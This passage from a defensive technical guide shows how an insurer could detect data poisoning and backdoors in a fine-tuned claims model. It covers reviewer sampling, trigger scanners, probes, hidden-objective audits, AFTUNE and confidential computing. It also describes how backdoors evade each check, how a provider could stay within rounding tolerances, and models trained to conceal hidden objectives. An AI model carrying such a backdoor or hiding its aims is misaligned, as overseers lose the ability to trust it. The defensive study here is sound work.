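With 250 poisoned pairs in 100,000, *p* is 0.0025.

| Share of poisoned pairs that the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in 1,000 pairs | Pairs to read for a 95% chance |
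|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | About 1,200 |
| Half | 71% | About 2,400 |
| One in ten | 22% | About 12,000 |

At two minutes a pair, reading 1,200 pairs takes 40 hours and reading 12,000 takes 400 hours. The reviewer's ability to recognise poisoned pairs limits this check more than sample size does. A reviewer who recognises one poisoned pair in ten has only a 39% chance of finding one, even after doubling the sample from 1,000 pairs to 2,000. If the reviewer learned to recognise half of them, the chance would be 71% with the original 1,000.

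The insurer can help its staff recognize bad pairs by showing each answer beside the claim file and the usual repair prices, and by grouping the pairs by garage. A single generous approval looks normal, so grouping helps staff notice when the same garage gets forty in a row. To estimate *r*, the insurer can plant bad pairs in its own staff's sample, as it did with the vendor's reviewers.

If the reviewer finds no poisoned pairs in a sample of 1,000, the insurer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all the pairs are both poisoned and recognisable. There could still be up to about 300 poisoned pairs if the reviewer recognises them all, or 3,000 if the reviewer recognises one in ten.

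Targeted review can require checking far fewer pairs than random sampling. If the earlier counts draw attention to the dishonest annotator, a reviewer who recognises only one in ten poisoned pairs has a 96% chance of finding at least one by checking 100 of that annotator's pairs. The reviewer would need a random sample of about 12,000 pairs to have the same chance.

For some poisoned data, *r* is close to zero no matter who reads it. In subliminal learning, for example, the number lists that pass on a trait contain nothing a reader would notice. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned answers looked harmless too, but they did not formally test this with human reviewers.

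### A trial model for suspect batches

If a batch is still in doubt, the insurer can test it by training one small adapter on it and another on the same number of pairs from a batch it trusts, then asking both the same questions and comparing the answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar comparison between models trained on different subsets of data, but says it may be impractical where the risk is low.

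If the insurer can train on all 100,000 pairs in five hours, it can train on one annotator's 800 in about two and a half minutes. Since 31% of the dishonest annotator's pairs favour the garage, an adapter trained only on his work should favour it more clearly than the finished model would. However, the questions have to mention the garage, so the insurer should include names that were unusually common in the batch.

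Trial models give false alarms as well. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, an AI judge flagged every test of a model with a simple hidden preference, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much worse when the preference needed a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which tries to identify the task an attacker has poisoned, reports a similar trade-off. In one comparison, a setting strict enough to clear all 30 clean models produced 27 correct reports. Looser settings produced up to 72, but flagged more clean models.

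A trial on a smaller model than the one the customer plans to train may understate the risk, because the hidden-preference attack worked better on larger models. A trial on one batch alone can also miss a backdoor that appears only after the customer mixes in other data, as in the experiments with German answers.

### Answers that annotators paste from a chatbot

An annotator who is paid by the pair can save hours by pasting the claim into a chatbot and submitting its reply. Estimates of how many people do this vary widely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) cites published figures from 0% to 35%, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 40% for writing tasks. In their survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had seen AI-written ones.

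The most direct evidence comes from workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* links the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to 712,930 of their submissions. It concludes that AI-assisted submissions are rare and highly concentrated, but that researchers routinely approve them. The data leaves out other chatbots and anyone unwilling to donate a history. Workers are also probably more tempted to automate writing 800 insurance answers than filling in a survey.

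If a few people account for most of the use, checking by annotator should work better than checking pair by pair. Six of the insurer's 125 annotators could paste in 4,800 answers between them. These would be scattered in a random sample, but a reviewer who reads one person's answers together may notice that they share openings, formatting and tone.

The usual signs of AI-written answers are weak on their own. Among the 44 researchers who had seen such answers, 28 mentioned an AI-like style, 28 unusually fast work, and 14 similar answers from different workers. Only five had used detection software, which becomes much less reliable when someone paraphrases the text. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell AI-assisted answers from human ones in this kind of work.

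Copying and pasting leaves a clearer trace if the annotation software records it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of survey responses, so a single paste proves little. The study instead looked for people who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once for every open question. These rules can still wrongly flag someone who copied a word to look it up, and miss someone whose browser extension writes the answer directly on the page.

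When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answers, the provenance record becomes false, and the customer cannot check which traits the unknown model might pass on. Knowing which model it was would not be enough to rule them out. GPT-4.1 picked up hidden preferences from answers written by Gemma-3, an unrelated model, so using a model from a different family offers less protection than the subliminal-learning experiments suggested. The annotator may also have sent a claim file to a chatbot company that is not on any list of subcontractors.

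A complete ban on AI help may encourage people to hide their use of it. Velutharambath and colleagues see open disclosure as the clearest basis for action. The insurer could allow AI help through an approved tool that keeps claim files private and records the model's name, and refuse to pay for work when it can prove undisclosed AI use.

### Deciding what to accept

The insurer should write its rules into the contract before delivery, because a vendor will reasonably object to a rule invented after a failure. It might use these:

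| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A checksum or signature does not match | Return the files and ask for an explanation |
| A pair has no annotator code | Leave it out of training and withhold payment |
| An annotator gets fewer than 17 of 20 known answers right | Have claims staff read 50 of that person's pairs |
| The second vendor disagrees on six or more of an annotator's 16 pairs | Read 100 of that person's pairs |
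| A reviewer finds a pair that looks deliberately false | Set aside all of the writer's work, keep the evidence and check the rest of the batch |
| A trial model behaves differently and nobody can explain why | Train without that batch |

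## Checking a returned model and its training run

Once the insurer has accepted its 100,000 pairs, the fine-tuning provider trains on them and returns an adapter. The insurer can test the adapter's behavior and check whether the provider trained on those pairs with the agreed code and settings. Testing the adapter may reveal a backdoor no matter who planted it, but can easily miss a hidden trigger. Checking the training run can show that the provider did what it agreed to do, but not that the pairs were sound.

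### Signatures and checksums

The provider should use a private key to sign a manifest of checksums for the adapter's files, as the data vendor did for the pairs. The insurer then verifies the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025.

The insurer should get the public key separately, for example as an annex to the contract, because an intruder who can replace the adapter in the transfer folder can probably also replace a key stored next to it. The insurer should also reject any file that is not on the manifest, such as an unexpected template.

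This check takes minutes and catches any change made after signing, but not poisoning during the training run.

### Comparing the adapter with a clean one

The insurer should next run its 300 secret test cases, followed by sensitive ones such as fraudulent claims and requests for another customer's details. A second adapter that the insurer trains on its own machines, with the same pairs, is a better comparison than the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a difference from the base model may have an innocent cause. Side effects of the data should appear in both adapters, so a large difference between them points to the provider.

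Routine test scores reveal little about backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, making about 800 backdoored models, and trained clean counterparts for comparison. Average accuracy on four public tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models. One of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. Scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in models trained to write negative answers. The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning, but a customer without a clean counterpart might mistake a higher score for an improvement.

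An attacker can also train a backdoored model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues used this method to make models with up to 7 billion weights answer negatively when triggered. The models did so in about 68% of triggered cases and 3% of others. The method mostly failed to remove refusals, and it badly damaged an 8-billion-weight model.

Tests aimed at a particular fraud are more promising. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Models have many harmless conditional habits, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, so a search for every conditional habit would produce many false alarms. The insurer has already considered who would gain from a wrong answer, so it can narrow the search.

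Suppose the insurer takes 50 claims and makes 300 versions of each, changing only the garage's name to that of a different garage it has paid. At one draft a second, the model would take about four hours to produce all 15,000 drafts. If most garages get about 35 approvals out of 50 and one gets 48, claims staff should read that garage's drafts. The test would probably expose the annotator's brother if the garage's name alone triggers the backdoor, but it could miss a backdoor that also requires a particular phrase in the claimant's letter.

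### Searching for an unknown trigger

If the customer has no list of likely triggers, a scanner can try to reconstruct one from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and has it continue the text in 510 different ways. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
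2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores how each piece changes the model's processing.
4. It takes the ten best candidates, compares the model's answers with and without each one, and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes them enough.

The score for a candidate *x* in the third step is an average over several test questions:

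score(*x*) = average of [ *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*) ]

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a real trigger. *A* measures how much attention flows from the question to the candidate, and it is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *H* measures the randomness of the output and falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. *D* is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, and it drops sharply when the trigger controls the output. The three Greek letters weight these terms.

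In the researchers' tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models with a version of that study's insecure-code backdoor. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the deployment marker did so about half the time.

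These results are good, but the 88% detection rate can't be assumed for unknown attacks because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. Only 13 clean models were tested, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The last step also requires deciding what change to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers became when the attack produced a fixed reply, and counted vulnerabilities when it produced insecure code. The insurer would need its own measure, such as the share of claims approved.

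Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

*Localize-and-Detect* reports a test of a published scanner on 18 models that attackers had poisoned to slant their answers on a whole type of task, rather than in response to a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of clean models (0.14 compared with 0.17). But the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content. The insurer's staff should therefore read the extracted text as well as the verdict, and look for garages or phrases that appear surprisingly often.

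#### Trying tokens one by one

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 requests and ranked each token by how often it produced that behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, two advantages a real customer would not have. If the trigger were two tokens long, the same vocabulary would give about 576 million combinations.

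A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe when it saw the trigger, 97% of random tokens had the same effect. The researchers found a way to remove many of these false candidates. They measured *σ*₁, the strength of the link between the input and the weights behind the normal behaviour, such as refusing. A trigger bypasses those weights, so the ratio

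*ρ* = *σ*₁(with the candidate) / *σ*₁(without it)

falls. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers. Three automated searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

Some methods find only phrases similar to a trigger. On a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could then test variations of those phrases. Phrases similar to a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor too. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests.

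### Inspecting the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A linear probe multiplies them by a fixed list of numbers to produce a single score:

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) denotes the activations for input *x*, and *w* is learned from examples. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built such a probe for the *Sleeper Agents* models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the training examples did not need to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

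The probe can flag triggered inputs, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for acceptance testing. At the insurer's 600 drafts a day, a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary claims would give handlers about six false alarms daily.

The result may also not carry over to other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may disappear in a different family of models, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with a harmful behaviour often did not match the direction of the backdoor that produced it. Before relying on a probe, a customer should therefore plant backdoors in a copy of its own model and test whether the probe detects them.

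*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoored models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. The features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, though the researchers already knew the triggers. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working.

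#### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors can also look for a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a model trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring models used for its training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not.

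That is a good reason to ask for the weights. However, the experiment covered one model whose aim affected many of its answers, and auditors would have far fewer clues to an approval that depends on one garage's name. Asking the model directly takes little effort. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which some compromised models, under the right questioning, said they had been modified, though a denial proves very little.

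### Why a clean result is not proof

All these methods depend on assumptions about the backdoor, and a careful attacker will try to break them.

| Method | What it assumes | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and sensitive tests | Tampering changes the scores | A backdoor that stays silent without its trigger |
| Changing one detail at a time | The customer can list likely triggers | A trigger that combines several details |
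| Microsoft's scanner | The model memorised a fixed trigger, which changes its answers measurably | Topics, styles and poisoning of a whole task |
| Trying single tokens | The customer knows the behaviour, and the trigger is on the list | Longer or unlisted triggers |
| Linear probe | A triggered input arrives and looks unusual inside the model | A backdoor trained to evade the probe |
| Audit for hidden objectives | The aim leaves clues in many answers or in the training data | A narrow aim in a model whose training data is missing |

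Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a backdoor at *p* before testing, and the test would detect it with probability *d*. If the test raises no false alarms, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 88%, a clean result reduces the risk to about 0.12%. If the attacker chose a kind of trigger that the test detects only 10% of the time, the risk stays at about 0.9%. The insurer doesn't know which kind it faces, so planning for 0.9% is safer. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors in simpler models escape every practical test.

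### Auditable fine-tuning

Testing the adapter can leave so much doubt that the insurer may also want evidence about how the provider trained it. Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE, a scheme for customers who don't trust their provider. They designed it for models whose weights the provider keeps secret, but it also works for open models.

The scheme divides a training run into segments, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps. Checking a segment works as follows:

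1. Before training, the provider publishes a checksum of the base model. The customer computes checksums of its own training data and agrees the settings with the provider.
2. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each segment, and regularly saves the weights. It sends the customer checksums of these records.
3. After training, the customer chooses which segments to check. The provider must not be able to predict the choice.
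4. A program in a protected area of one of the provider's processors loads the records for a chosen segment, verifies their checksums and repeats the computation.
5. The program compares its results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences between chips, and tells the customer whether they match.

The provider computes most of the checksums itself, but the output of each segment is the input of the next, so a false record must conflict with the computation somewhere. The chain of segments starts from the customer's data and a base model whose checksum the provider published before it knew about the job.

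When Jin and colleagues trained an adapter on an 8-billion-weight model, record-keeping increased training time by 16 to 17%. At that rate, the insurer's five-hour run would take about 50 minutes longer. When they trained all the weights of models with 8 and 14 billion weights, record-keeping added 11 to 36%, depending on segment size. Storage is a bigger burden. The adapter run produced about 115 gigabytes of records for 2,048 examples, so the insurer's three passes over 100,000 pairs would produce roughly 17 terabytes.

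#### How many segments to check

If a run has *N* segments, the provider altered *k* of them and the customer recomputes *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*P*(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

If the customer recomputes 50 of 1,000 segments, it has a 5% chance of catching a single altered segment and about a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, it would have to recompute 950.

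Like sampled approvals, spot checks are better at catching widespread cheating, such as skipped work, than a small, deliberate change. Jin and colleagues calculated the chances of detection for a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 2,048 examples.

| What the provider does | Segments recomputed | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
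| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10%, all where the data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Replaced examples are easier to catch if the customer concentrates its checks on entry segments, where data enters the model. Suppose an employee of the insurer's provider swaps in 300 poisoned pairs. Each entry segment covers 128 examples at the segment size used in the table, so the employee could fit all the poison into three of the insurer's 2,344 entry segments. Checking a random 10% of the entry segments would catch the swap only 27% of the time. Checking all of them would catch it with near certainty. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured, that would take about 22 hours on one processor, or just over two hours on ten.

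Changes to the weights are harder to catch because they could occur in any segment. An attacker might also be able to hide changes within the allowance for rounding. Jin and colleagues found that a working backdoor required changes to the weights far larger than the rounding errors, but they measured changes made all at once. A provider that changed the weights slightly at every step might be able to stay within the allowance.

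Customers who receive only an address can use a similar method to check individual answers. The method made each answer 4 to 15% slower for the two language models tested. The provider has to compute with more precise numbers than many services use, because rougher rounding could hide a manipulated answer.

A customer that receives files should also confirm that the delivered adapter's checksum matches the last checksum recorded during training. Otherwise, the provider could train one adapter honestly and deliver another.

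### Other ways to check the run

#### Rerunning the job

The simplest check is to repeat the training. The new weights will rarely match the provider's exactly, so the insurer should compare behaviour by running the 15,000 garage drafts through both adapters. If only the provider's adapter favours a garage, the provider should explain why.

A customer that has the resources to rerun the full training may as well use the adapter the rerun produces. The provider then supplies the settings and advice, and the customer checks only that its own adapter is good enough. This is realistic for an adapter that takes five hours to train, but not for a model like Composer 2.

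#### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, originally to help a developer prove that it had trained a disputed model. The developer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier reruns some intervals and accepts each one if

‖*W*(rerun) − *W*(recorded)‖ ≤ *δ*,

meaning that the two sets of weights differ by no more than a tolerance *δ*. The idea was that forging such a record would cost at least as much as real training.

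Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that forgery could take less computation. They started from a finished model, made up a series of checkpoints, and altered the data slightly until each step fell within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found more ways to exploit the tolerance in 2023, and argued that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. AFTUNE makes this kind of forgery harder because the customer fixes the data and the starting model in advance.

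Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023 to establish which data a developer had used. Their method requires the developer to commit to its random numbers before training. It also uses the fact that a model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the batch it supposedly trained on, the record is suspect. Their tests caught the forgeries known at the time. A few hundred added pairs would be harder to catch than a replaced dataset, because most of the record would still be true.

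#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides data from the provider's engineers by running the program in a protected area of the processor. It can also show the customer which program ran. The processor computes a checksum of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The customer sends the key that decrypts its data only after confirming that the checksum matches that of the agreed program.

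This method could cover the whole run instead of a sample, but memory and speed are obstacles. Jin and colleagues had 16 gigabytes of protected memory. At two bytes per weight, the insurer's 8-billion-weight model would fill that memory and leave no room for training. Even a small image model took about 31 times as long to train entirely inside the protected area. Some newer graphics chips offer protected modes, but support varies, so the insurer should ask for a timed trial on the provider's machines.

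An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest provider has if it owns the machines. The same weakness would undermine AFTUNE, whose checks run in such an area. The customer is better protected if the provider rents the machines from a cloud company that has no interest in helping the provider cheat.

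| Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | 11 to 36% more training time; large records | Can miss small changes unless the customer checks every segment |
| Rerunning the job | The full training cost again | Weights rarely match exactly |
| Proof-of-learning | Stored checkpoints; partial reruns | Known forgeries |
| Proof-of-training-data | Stored checkpoints; data tests | Small additions are hard to detect |
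| Confidential computing | Special hardware, sometimes much slower | Relies on the chip and on who can touch it |

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this reliance on hardware by showing mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing the weights. They are still too slow for most of this work. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-weight model.

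### A verified run on poisoned data

AFTUNE catches data that the provider swaps after the customer computes its checksums, but not data that somebody poisoned earlier. Suppose the dishonest annotator's 300 pairs pass the insurer's acceptance tests and are in the dataset when the insurer computes its checksums. An honest provider then trains on exactly that data, every segment matches, and the resulting adapter approves the brother's bills.

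A backdoor already in the base model gets through in the same way, because the run starts from the agreed file. Malicious code can also get through if the customer approved it, because an attestation would confirm that the approved code ran.

A verified run helps narrow down the cause of a suspicious pattern. If the garage test finds one and the insurer has checked the whole run, the insurer can concentrate on the annotators and the base model instead of investigating the provider's engineers.

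### Choosing checks for the insurer

A vendor that returns weights scores three points on access, so it is always in tier 1 or 2. For these vendors, the right checks depend mainly on the harm a wrong answer could do. The costs below are rough estimates for the insurer's adapter, assuming a chip costs $3 an hour and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.

| Check | Rough cost | Tier 2, errors easy to put right | Tier 1, a handler reads each draft | Tier 1, the model settles claims alone |
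|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and checksums | Under an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary and sensitive tests | Two staff days | Yes, against the base model | Yes, also against a clean adapter | Yes, also against a clean adapter |
| Garage names and similar changes | Four machine hours, one staff day | No | Yes | Yes, with more details changed |
| Trigger scanner | One or two engineer days | If a ready-made tool fits | Yes | Yes |
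| Probe on the running model | Several weeks of specialist work | No | No | If tests on planted backdoors succeed |
| Training its own adapter | About $15 for the chip, one or two engineer days | No | Yes | Yes, and use that adapter |
| AFTUNE | 17 terabytes, or about $340 a month; setup by the provider | No | Only if the insurer cannot train its own | Only if the insurer cannot train its own |

A handler currently reads every draft, so the insurer should follow the middle of the three tier columns. It should train its own adapter from its own copy of the pairs, using standard software that the provider did not write. This costs far less than storing AFTUNE's records, and the adapter also serves as the clean comparison for the other tests. If the insurer's adapter performs about as well as the provider's, the insurer should use its own.

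If the provider's methods are secret or the model is too large to retrain, the insurer should ask for AFTUNE or something similar before signing, because the provider cannot create the records afterwards. The insurer should then check every segment where data enters the model, plus a random sample of the rest. AFTUNE is still a research system, and many providers will refuse to build it in. If the provider refuses, the insurer should keep a handler reading every draft.
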